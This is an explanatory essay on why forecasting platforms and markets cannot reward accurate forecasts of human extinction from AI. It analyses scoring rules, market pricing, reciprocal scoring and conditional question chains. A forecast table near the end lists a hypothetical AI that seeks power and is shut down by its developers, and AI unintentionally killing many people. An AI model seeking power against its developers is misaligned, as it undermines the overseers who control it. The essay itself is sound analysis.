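# Why forecasting platforms cannot reward accurate predictions of AI extinction

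## How the reward for a correct extinction forecast disappears

A forecasting platform is a website where people assign probabilities to future events and later learn how accurate they were. On Metaculus, forecasters earn points and build a track record. On Manifold, a prediction market, they trade on outcomes with a play currency called mana. Both sites host questions about whether humanity will survive to a given date. A user called jzima wrote the busiest of these on Metaculus, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, in November 2017, and about 1,800 people have since made forecasts on it.

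An extinction question resolves YES only if no humans remain by a stated date. At resolution, the platform declares the outcome and pays or scores the forecasters, so anyone who correctly forecast YES would be dead before receiving the reward. Users of these platforms have pointed this out since at least 2020, at first half-jokingly. The missing reward could push forecasts too low, but it is hard to say by how much, because forecasters have other reasons to be honest and because, in a market, the long wait for a payout distorts the price in the opposite direction.

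### How platforms score and pay

Suppose Metaculus scored each forecaster by the probability they had given to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works through this case with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80, so this rule would reward forecasters for exaggerating.

A proper scoring rule is a formula that removes this temptation because forecasters expect their best score when they report their true probability. Metaculus builds its scores on one such rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On the die, the honest 17% now averages −0.45, against −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%. The rule works because confident mistakes lower the score sharply. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if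 they are right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong.

Metaculus shows forecasters two rescaled versions of the log score. The Baseline score gives 0 for an answer of 50% and 100 for a perfect answer. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a Baseline score of +28 if they report 80%, +21 if they report 90% and −34 if they report 99%.

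Manifold uses a market instead of such a scoring formula. Users buy YES shares, which pay $1 (or the equivalent in mana) if the event happens and nothing otherwise, or NO shares, which pay the same amount if it doesn't happen. The two prices add up to $1, and people read the YES price as a probability. A trader who thinks an event is 40% likely and sees YES at 30 cents expects to make 10 cents a share. Buying YES pushes its price up towards the trader's estimate. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% buys NO, which pushes the YES price down. Anyone who trades against their own belief loses on average, and over time the money moves to people whose beliefs are more accurate.

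### The extinction weight

All of this takes for granted that a point is worth the same to the forecaster whichever way the question goes. Write *p* for the forecaster's true probability of extinction and *q* for the probability they report. Write *w* for the extinction weight, meaning how much they value a reward due after extinction, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as good as any other). Under the log score, the reward they expect is

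*wp* · ln(*q*) + (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − *q*).

To find the best report, set the derivative with respect to *q* to zero. That gives *wp*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), and therefore

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

The odds in the best report are the forecaster's true odds multiplied by *w*. For a forecaster whose true belief is 20%, or odds of one to four, the results are as follows.

| Extinction weight *w* | Best report when *p* = 20% |
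|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0 | 0% |

Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1% on a yes-or-no question, so in practice the last row means 0.1%. If humanity survives, the honest forecast of 20% earns +68 Baseline points and 0.1% earns +99.9. If humanity dies out, 20% scores −132 and 0.1% scores −897. For a forecaster who weighs both outcomes fully, switching from 20% to 0.1% lowers the expected score from +28 to −99. For a forecaster with *w* = 0, the score after extinction doesn't matter, so 0.1% is better by 32 points. The Peer score does not help, because it subtracts other people's log scores, which the forecaster cannot change, so the best *q* stays the same.

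A market leads to the same expression. Suppose a YES share costs *c*. If extinction comes, the buyer gains 1 − *c*, but each dollar is worth only *w* to them. Otherwise, they lose *c*. The trade breaks even when *wp*(1 − *c*) = (1 − *p*)*c*, which gives *c* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*). A trader with *p* = 20% and *w* = 0.1 should pay at most 2.4 cents for a YES share. For 20 cents to be a fair price, the same trader would have to think extinction 71% likely. This formula slightly overstates the break-even price because it also discounts the stake the trader would have kept by not buying. Someone who would have enjoyed spending that money before extinction should pay at most *wp*, which is 2 cents here.

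*w* may be above zero, because some YES outcomes would leave somebody to collect the reward. One Manifold question on extinction before 2030 counts only biological humans, so it would resolve YES if every human had become a computer upload. The uploaded holders of YES shares could then collect their mana, provided Manifold still existed. If a forecaster thinks a tenth of the YES outcomes are like this, and cares about points as much as ever in those outcomes, then *w* is 0.1 and the formula gives a best report of 2.4%.

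The same reasoning applies to ordinary financial markets. The efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices already reflect what investors know, and some people had argued from it that low interest rates show investors do not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a post on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, replied that a bet on early AGI only ties up an investor's money until it is useless, because the investor has either died or become too rich to need it. Investors who expect AGI soon would do better to spend more now. By the post's estimate, something like tens of millions of people would have to do that before interest rates moved.

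### A record that only survivors keep

Forecasts of extinction can drift down even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose one honest forecaster puts the risk at 20% and another puts it at 1%. People can compute their scores only if the question resolves NO, in which case the first forecaster gets ln 0.8 = −0.223 and the second gets ln 0.99 = −0.010. If the true risk was 20%, the first forecaster has the better expected log score, −0.50 against −0.93. But that advantage comes entirely from the −4.6 that the second would get in the event of extinction, when nobody would be left to record it, so the first forecaster scores worse on any leaderboard that people can read.

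Platforms use forecasters' track records. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021) summarised a series of Metaculus questions with aggregates that weight each forecaster by skill, estimated from relative performance on typically many hundreds of resolved forecasts. Every short-dated extinction question that enters such a record shifts some weight away from the people who gave extinction a higher chance. The shift must be small so far, because a few questions among hundreds hardly change an average, and a question that closes in 2100 has not changed it at all. It would be much larger for forecasters who specialised in extinction.

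Forecasters who copy each other can spread a low number further. The headline figure on a Metaculus question, called the Community Prediction, is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*. Anyone who can see it can copy it. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argued that platforms encourage this copying when they reward forecasting on many questions. One of the two, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster at the time, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median without thinking. Copying makes the aggregate slow to react to new information. Metaculus retired the points system that rewarded forecasting on many questions in late 2023, but it acknowledges that copying the Community Prediction earns decent scores and still hides it at the start of many tournament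 questions for that reason.

Forecasters can also pick up a bias from a scoring rule without noticing. Good Judgment Open, another platform, used a rule that rewarded forecasters for starting with too high a probability on events that could happen at any time. Sempere and Lawsen found that early forecasts were too high on a question there about whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office. They did not think anybody had done this on purpose. One question is weak evidence, but it fits their suggestion that people treat a flawed score as feedback on how well they are forecasting. A forecaster who loses points every time they take the risk of extinction seriously may conclude that they overestimate it.

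### The cost of waiting

In markets, the delay before resolution instead pushes the YES price up. A trader who buys a NO share cannot use that money until the question resolves, and the return they give up in the meantime is the lock-up cost. If a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar due in four years is worth 1/1.05⁴ today, or about 82 cents. On a four-year question, even a trader certain that humanity will survive should not pay more than that for a NO share, so nobody gains by pushing YES below about 18 cents. This floor is about 5 cents on a one-year question and about 39 cents on a ten-year question.

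Real markets on unrelated subjects show the effect. Polymarket, a cryptocurrency betting site, ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return*, published by Protos, reported YES at 2.9%, a price at which a trader had to put $971,000 on NO to make $29,000 by the end of the year. In *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, the AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman attributed the price to the time value of money, explaining that YES buyers were betting that NO holders would want their cash back early. He added that even a market guaranteed to resolve NO would trade above zero as long as traders disagreed about how much they would want cash later. *No, the Polymarket price does not mean we can immediately conclude…*, a post on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI risk, applied the point to a bird flu market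 that stood at 16%. The post argued that paying 84 cents for a dollar later is a loan, and that a reader may decline to make it while still thinking a pandemic less than 16% likely.

The lock-up cost reduces the value of either share on the four-year question to 82% of what it would otherwise be. When this is combined with the extinction weight, a trader with *p* = 20% and *w* = 0.1 should buy YES only below 2.0 cents, and NO only when YES is above 19.7 cents. Between those prices the trader does best not to trade, so the price could stay at 3 cents as easily as at 17. It is then set by people who trade to express a view and accept a losing position as the cost of doing so.

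A trader does not have to hold a share until resolution, though. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this point about a market on global warming by 2121. Someone who buys YES at 50 cents might sell at 80 cents after ten years of fast warming, without waiting for 2121. The column added that this works only if information arrives gradually. Whether it would for AI extinction is disputed, since a sudden catastrophe would give no such warning. The seller also needs a buyer, and that buyer has less time left to find the next one. The last person to hold the YES share cannot sell it, so the formula above still applies to them.

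### The joke and the replies to it

The critique goes back to a comment on the Metaculus question about extinction by 2100. Its writer advised forecasters to "assign the lowest possible probability", because that would earn the most points if humanity survived, and nobody would be interested in the outcome if it did not. The writer added that the comment was pseudo-humorous. In 2020 Linch, then one of the most active Metaculus users, listed reasons on the EA Forum to distrust the site's extinction forecasts. Linch wrote that forecasters had no incentive to do well on these questions, that the feedback was horrible, and that some people had joked about betting low. Linch hoped they were joking, but another heavy user replied that several of them were not, and that they cared more about feeling clever for gaming the system.

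Linch quoted the comment again in February 2021, in the discussion under Tamay's post. This time a commenter called Pablo objected that the supposedly optimal strategy was hardly worth following, because by 2100 the forecaster would almost certainly be dead, Metaculus would be gone, or the points would no longer matter. Pablo later estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus would still exist, a 1% chance that the forecaster would be alive and, given both, perhaps a 15% chance that the forecaster would still care. The chance of all three is about one in 10,000. Linch thought the chance of being alive should be somewhat higher because of "the big correlated stuff that EAs care about", presumably meaning that a world that survives the century may also have learned to extend lives.

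Pablo's reply weakens the incentive to misreport but leaves the derivation intact. A forecaster who cares only about points should still report 0.1%, because a one-in-10,000 chance of a reward if humanity survives is better than no reward if it goes extinct. But the advantage of reporting 0.1% instead of an honest 20% falls from 32 Baseline points to about three thousandths of a point in expectation, and as Pablo said, "even the slightest concern for accuracy" should outweigh that.

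The same arithmetic shows why the critique has more force on short horizons, as Pablo conceded. Take a question that resolves in four years, and suppose a 95% chance that the forecaster lives that long if humanity does, a 90% chance that the platform survives and a 50% chance that the forecaster still cares. These invented figures multiply to 43%, several thousand times Pablo's estimate. In a market, the lock-up floor is also lower on a short question, so traders can push the price down further. However, five years can still be too long for the temptation to return. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster who was openly playing for points and ranked in the top 1% on a platform called CSET-Foretell, writing about a question on antitrust lawsuits that could resolve NO only after five years: "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

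Most people on these sites are probably not playing for points to that extent. They forecast out of curiosity or because they think the answers are useful, and those motives don't require anyone to be alive at resolution. Metaculus relies on such motives when it encourages forecasters to predict what they truly believe on questions where extinction biases the incentives. Pablo wanted the community to treat point-maximising on socially valuable questions as a kind of defection that people should feel bad about. He was uneasy about discussing the subject at all, because doing so might teach people the strategy or convince honest forecasters that everyone else was cheating. These hopes are reasonable, but they rely on a norm instead of a reward, and a proper scoring rule exists so that a platform doesn't have to rely on norms.

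In 2023, LessWrong readers objected to a Manifold question on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. One of them wrote that the price does not reflect probabilities faithfully if YES cannot make money in either outcome. Manifold's side granted that markets on existential risk are much less reliable than others, but argued that play money helps because people can care more about being right than about making a profit when the profit is only mana. They conceded that such a market would never work with real money. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* (Michael Dickens, 2025) quotes Linch's list, by then five years old, as one reason to trust personal estimates over any of the published aggregates.

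Another LessWrong reader argued that the markets' bias cannot be very bad because their forecasts roughly match surveys of AI experts. The other person in the exchange accepted that most traders were probably answering in good faith. But if traders ignore the payout, the market loses the feature that was supposed to make it better than a survey and becomes an oddly weighted poll of whoever chose to trade.

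## What the published extinction figures measure

Published estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 range from about 1% on Metaculus to 14% on Manifold. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in who answered and what each question counts. The lack of a reward for accurate predictions of extinction may lower some of the estimates, but it is probably not the main reason they are low, because a tournament that rewarded forecasters without waiting for the outcome produced similar estimates.

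### The numbers on both sites

jzima's question on Metaculus covers every cause of extinction. lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, asked about AI alone. The threshold of 5,000 is close to extinction: *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post comparing the two sites' forecasts, cites a median estimate across species of 4,169 individuals for the smallest population that can survive in the wild. will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, asked about the period just after AGI arrives. On Manifold, Dillard's page in *Manifold Creator*, a listing of markets by author, includes one on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100.

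| Question | Site | Figure | People | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will humans go extinct before 2100? | Metaculus | 1% | about 1,800 | October 2025 |
| Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals? | Metaculus | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct? | Metaculus | 2% | 142 | October 2025 |
| Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100 | Manifold | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |

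Manifold's figure is fourteen times the figure on jzima's question, even though AI is only one of the ways humans could die out.

### What the median hides

Because the Community Prediction is a median, it doesn't depend on how far above it the higher forecasts are. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* page showed a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1% among 44 forecasters. If both figures count everyone equally, the lower half averaged at most 1%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 37%. will_aldred's question had the same shape in October 2024, when Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* page showed a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2% among 70 forecasters. That puts the upper half at 25% or more. (The extra weight on recent forecasts makes these approximations.)

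A crowd that agreed the risk is small could also produce a median of 1%, but these forecasters disagreed. About half thought the risk was 1% or less, and the others on average thought it was very serious. A reader who considers each forecaster equally likely to be right should use the mean. But a few careless or joking answers can't move the median much, whereas one forecast of 99% raises the mean of 44 forecasts by about two points. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a Metaculus mean of 5% in March 2026 for human extinction "or almost extinction" by 2100.

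Using the median also affects how much point-maximising can distort the published figure. Someone who believes 20% but enters 0.1% moves the median only because their forecast falls below it instead of above it. A few such people hardly matter in a large crowd with many forecasts near the median. But a small, divided crowd may have almost no forecasts between 1% and 10%, and then a handful of dishonest answers could change the published figure a great deal.

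### Whether the forecasts fit together

Around 2023, a Manifold user called jack defended a price of 14% for AI extinction before 2030 by multiplying five Metaculus forecasts:

- a 50% chance of a weak form of AGI by the start of 2027
- a 48% chance that superintelligence follows within three years
- a 50% chance that the transition to superintelligence goes badly
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity kills at least 95%
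- a 40% chance that humanity dies out after a loss of 95%.

The product is a 3.6% chance of extinction this decade. At the time, jzima's question about extinction this century stood at 1.4%. Extinction this decade can't be more likely than extinction this century, so the forecasts appear to contradict each other.

But the chain leaves out the probability that a bad transition kills at least a tenth of humanity. The transition question counts a transition as good only if "widely held moral ideals" direct the future, and a transition can fail that test without killing anyone. If the missing probability were 39%, the product would fall to 1.4%. The final forecast also allows twenty years for the survivors to die out, so extinction could come well after 2030. jack had reasons to think the product was too low, since early AGI and fast superintelligence are probably correlated and an AI might be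 more likely than a pandemic to kill the survivors. jack also advised readers not to take the number too seriously.

Michael Dickens similarly compared a 0.3% chance of extinction on jzima's question with Metaculus' Ragnarök series, a set of linked questions on global catastrophes that implied a 12.16% chance of losing more than 95% of the population by 2100. An alternative Metaculus aggregate implied 3.66%. An EA Forum commenter replied that extinction and a 95% loss are different events. Forecasts of 0.5% for extinction and 3.5% for the 95% loss are consistent if one in seven such losses ends in extinction.

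More recent numbers seem to weaken the accusation that Metaculus contradicts itself on extinction. In October 2025, it gave a 33% chance that the population would fall by a tenth within five years at some point before 2100, and a 27% chance that AI would be the cause if it did. Earlier that year, it gave a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe of this size would kill at least 95% of people, and a 22% chance that extinction would follow within twenty years if the population fell below 400 million. The product of these four numbers is 1.0%, the same as the figure on jzima's question. However, this match leaves no room for other causes of extinction, and it depends on the dates chosen. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* gave 40% instead of 27% for the chance that AI would be the cause, which would raise the product to 1.5%.

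Some of the published figures still seem inconsistent. According to the same post, Metaculus users put existential risk at 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030, whereas will_aldred's question stood at 2% in October 2025. Existential risk usually includes a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. For someone who expects AGI by 2030, both numbers can be right only if about one in 25 existential catastrophes kills everyone within five years. Two Manifold markets cited in the post contradict each other. Traders gave AI a 56% chance of killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 but a 55% chance of killing at least 1,000. Each market had fewer than fifteen traders.

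Different questions are also answered by different people. A commenter under Tamay's post warned that Metaculus forecasts on a single topic can be inconsistent for this reason. The 22% estimate above came from 44 people, about a fortieth of the number who answered jzima's question. Forecasters also disagree on the same question. When asked whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, a quarter of them said 15% or less and a quarter said 87.5% or more.

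### Mana-weighted polls

A LessWrong commenter described many of Manifold's AI doom markets as "mana-weighted polls", and Scrooge McDuck wrote in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that they "trade more like opinion polls". Unlike in an ordinary poll, a trader who stakes 10,000 mana moves the price more than one who stakes 100. This weighting is useful on most questions, because the people with the most mana have usually been right before. But skilled traders have little reason to buy YES on an extinction question, so the weighting there mostly favours people willing to spend mana on an opinion.

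Prices on distant questions support this reading. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found that Manifold's markets on AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. If traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the lock-up floor on a question closing in 2100 would be about 97 cents. Traders who compared returns this way would not have pushed the price down to near 13 cents.

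Two markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 give a rough idea of how much the missing reward might lower the price. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction very likely, set his market to close in 2027 without an answer, so traders could profit from price changes while still alive. It stood at 13%, though that price reflected only what traders thought other traders would pay. A market by Martin Randall without this feature stood at 5%. If the missing reward explained the whole difference, the formula for the extinction weight would give a *w* of about 0.35. Another explanation, given in the post, is that people who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to find his market. Both probably contribute, in which case *w* is higher than 0.35.

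### A reward that forecasters can collect

A better test is to reward forecasters before the event. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do this. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two independent groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and wins more money the closer they come. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as both groups have answered, so the extinction weight no longer matters.

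The method assumes that the truth is the easiest thing for people to agree on when they can't talk to each other. The paper gives an example with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. They win only if all three give the same answer, but any of these answers will do, including 0. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the work, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, their best strategy is to do the work too.

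The paper also describes a forecaster who cares about the truth with weight *α* and about the prize with weight *π*. Both losses grow with the square of the error, so the best forecast is a weighted average:

*f* = (*α* × estimate of the truth + *π* × expected average of the others) / (*α* + *π*).

In the paper's model, forecasters' information differs only by random error, so each person's best guess about the others' answers is also their best guess about the truth, and they report it honestly. But a forecaster who thinks the others are biased has a reason to move their answer toward the others'. Someone who believes the risk of extinction is 20%, expects the others to say 2% and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth should answer 6.5%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from people with strong track records. That is a good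 answer for questions about elections, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

To test reciprocal scoring, the researchers asked members of the public ten questions in early June 2021 about things that would be known on 30 June, such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. After exclusions, 1,284 participants remained, randomly assigned to three groups. In one group, the five people closest to the actual outcomes won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five people closest to an expert panel's forecasts. The control group had a lottery. The researchers standardised everyone's squared errors against the control group's, so lower scores mean greater accuracy. The median was −0.53 for people rewarded on outcomes and −0.52 for people rewarded on the panel's forecasts, which was not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.40). The control group's median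 was −0.34, significantly worse than both. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61, *p* = 0.03).

So people can forecast almost as well when the reward depends on other forecasters. But everyone could look up recent data on these questions, so the experiment shows little about what happens when evidence is scarce and people interpret it differently.

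### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommended reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, for existential risk, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute tried it in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group and finally with the other group. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions and also offered money for persuading others.

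The superforecasters' median estimate for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' median was 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Participants who were better at predicting others' views tended to give lower estimates of the risk.

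The superforecasters had a reward they could collect, yet they gave the same 1% for all causes as the crowd on Metaculus. Their forecast should have been higher if the missing reward were the main thing keeping forecasts low, so this is fairly good evidence that many people who give low numbers believe them. However, nobody randomly assigned people to one reward or the other, and the experts' higher figure leaves room for some effect on Metaculus.

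The tournament can't show that the low numbers are right. Reciprocal scoring gives a group full marks even when all its members make the same mistake. The link between predicting others well and seeing less risk may also arise because superforecasters made up more than half of the participants, so people with low estimates had more participants who shared their view. The expert sample may have leaned toward high estimates. About 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19%.

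By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
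|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, so the accuracy results don't show that the experts are closer to the truth on extinction. The results on AI do weaken one reason for trusting the superforecasters' 0.38%, since slow AI progress would be a reason to expect less risk this century, but they don't provide a better estimate.

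### Whether any number has a sound basis

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that better incentives would not solve the problem. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. AI extinction has no comparable past events and no reliable theory, so in their view forecasts of it are only guesses. They add that reciprocal scoring can't help if more effort doesn't bring forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters in any future tournament would anchor on the XPT medians.

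They also don't think a good track record would show whom to trust. They calculate that if two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never entered anything below 1%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell from log scores which was better. Someone could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a lifetime without anyone noticing.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published numbers are too high. One of their reasons is that the log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which pushes uncertain forecasters towards the upper end of their range. This reason fails for extinction, because no one would be left to apply the penalty. Their other reason is that people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. This reason is more convincing, and it does not depend on the scoring rule.

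Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argued that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy alongside tools such as scenario planning, and that they let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. The XPT's near-term results show that such tracking is possible, but it doesn't yet establish whose extinction estimate to believe. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that the two cannot be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary if the forecasts are so unreliable. They answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify their numbers first. This answer concerns the burden of proof and would not make a low estimate better supported than a high one.

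### The alarm of September 2026

These distinctions began to matter to many more people in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that a 10% p(doom), or probability of doom, can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but almost nobody outside would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

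The numbers also changed meaning as people repeated them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that Hubinger's figure sounded more scientific than it was, but she moved his deadline from "within the next decade" to 2030. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction and contrasted it with experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

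## Conditional and proxy questions

A platform cannot reward anyone for correctly forecasting extinction, but it can reward accurate forecasts of events that would make extinction more or less likely. Several kinds of question do this, but all of them leave at least one number that survivors can't check, such as the chance that a large disaster goes on to kill everyone. Any conclusion about extinction depends on that number.

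### A warning event

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a warning event, such as a lethal accident caused by an AI system. They think extinction is 20% likely if the event happens and 5% likely if it doesn't. Their overall estimate of the extinction risk is then 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%.

Metaculus has a format for such forecasts called a conditional pair. It consists of two questions about the same outcome, one of which counts if the event happens and the other if it doesn't. Metaculus introduced the format with an example about whether Alphabet would decline, depending on whether Bing had at least 5% of the search market in March 2024. In that example, Metaculus can score both the forecast about Bing and the forecast on whichever of the two questions counts.

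When the outcome being forecast is doom, only the 30% forecast is scored normally. The 20% and 5% forecasts are conditional probabilities of extinction, so the extinction weight applies to both. A forecaster with *w* = 0.1 does best by reporting 2.4% and 0.5% instead. Combined with an honest 30%, these imply a total probability of 1.1%, less than an eighth of the 9.5% the forecaster believes.

Even for the warning question, reporting the true 30% earns the best expected score only if the question resolves before extinction could happen. Otherwise, forecasters are scored only if humanity survives. Humanity survives with a warning in 24% of cases and without one in 66.5%, so the warning comes in 24/90.5, or 26.5%, of the cases where humanity survives. A forecaster who cares only about points should report 26.5%. The gap widens as extinction after the warning becomes more likely. If that likelihood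 were 80%, the warning would come in only 8.3% of the cases where humanity survives.

### The Ragnarök series

The Ragnarök series on Metaculus splits the risk into three questions. The first is Tamay's (2018) *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%…*. The second is whether AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe occurred, and the third is whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%.

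| Step | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years | 35% | 398 | August 2025 |
| AI is the cause | 25% | 468 | June 2026 |
| The AI catastrophe reduces the population by at least 95% | 30% | 309 | November 2025 |

The product is 2.6%. The first step is fairly easy to score, since nine in ten people would survive the smallest catastrophe that counts. For the third step, even a NO requires a catastrophe that has killed at least a tenth of humanity, and a YES leaves at most one person in twenty alive. Suppose half of all people survive the average NO outcome. A forecaster is then at least ten times as likely to be alive after a NO as after a YES, which is equivalent to an extinction weight of 0.1 or less. Someone who believes 30% should report at most 4.1%, and the product falls to about 0.4%. The calculation also assumes that Metaculus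 would still be running after losing 95% of its users.

Few forecasters are likely to go to this trouble. The third question counts only if an AI catastrophe happens, which has a probability of about 9% according to the first two forecasts, and Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) lists its scheduled resolution as June 2101. But this also gives forecasters little reason to think hard about the answer, and no outcome will correct them for decades. In October 2024, the forecasts for the first two steps were 30% and 37%, and the forecast on Tamay's question about the third was 68%, for a product of 7.5%. The product later fell to 2.6%, mostly because the third forecast dropped, though Metaculus had also lowered its forecast on the second step by June 2026. New forecasters may have joined, or people may have had good reasons to change their minds, but nobody has learned whether the earlier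 or later forecast was better.

### Conditional Trees

The usefulness of a chain of questions depends on the events chosen for it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find better events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each and asked for events, at least 10% likely, that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. They offered $1,000 for any interview that led to one of the most valuable questions. They wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers, and eight superforecasters rated them, spending about a minute on each question. The same superforecasters then spent about twenty minutes on each of a selection of these questions, which also went to eleven experts who were worried about AI.

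The researchers ranked questions by their value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about extinction. The uncertainty in a probability *x* is its entropy:

*H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*).

If the event has probability *r*, and the chance of extinction is *p*₁ with it, *p*₀ without it and *p* overall, then

value of information = *H*(*p*) − *r* · *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *r*) · *H*(*p*₀).

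For the warning event above, this is 0.453 − 0.417 = 0.036, or 7.9% of the original uncertainty. The share is small even though the event quadruples the risk, because doom remains unlikely whether or not the warning comes, and most of the uncertainty is about what happens afterwards.

By this measure, few real questions did as well as the invented one. For four of the questions, the table shows the average share of uncertainty that each group expected the question to remove.

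| Event | Chance (superforecasters) | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6% | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, banking, travel or similar, by 2030 | 16% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI for seeking power, by 2050 | 38% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| No AGI that tests and experts judge to be aligned, by 2070 | 34% | 0.4% | 14.7% |

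Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold (*p* = 0.025). This is promising for the method, but the evidence for the ranking of individual questions is weak, as no difference between any two was statistically significant. One superforecaster produced most of the 3.6% in the second row by giving the event a 0.5% chance and saying it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%.

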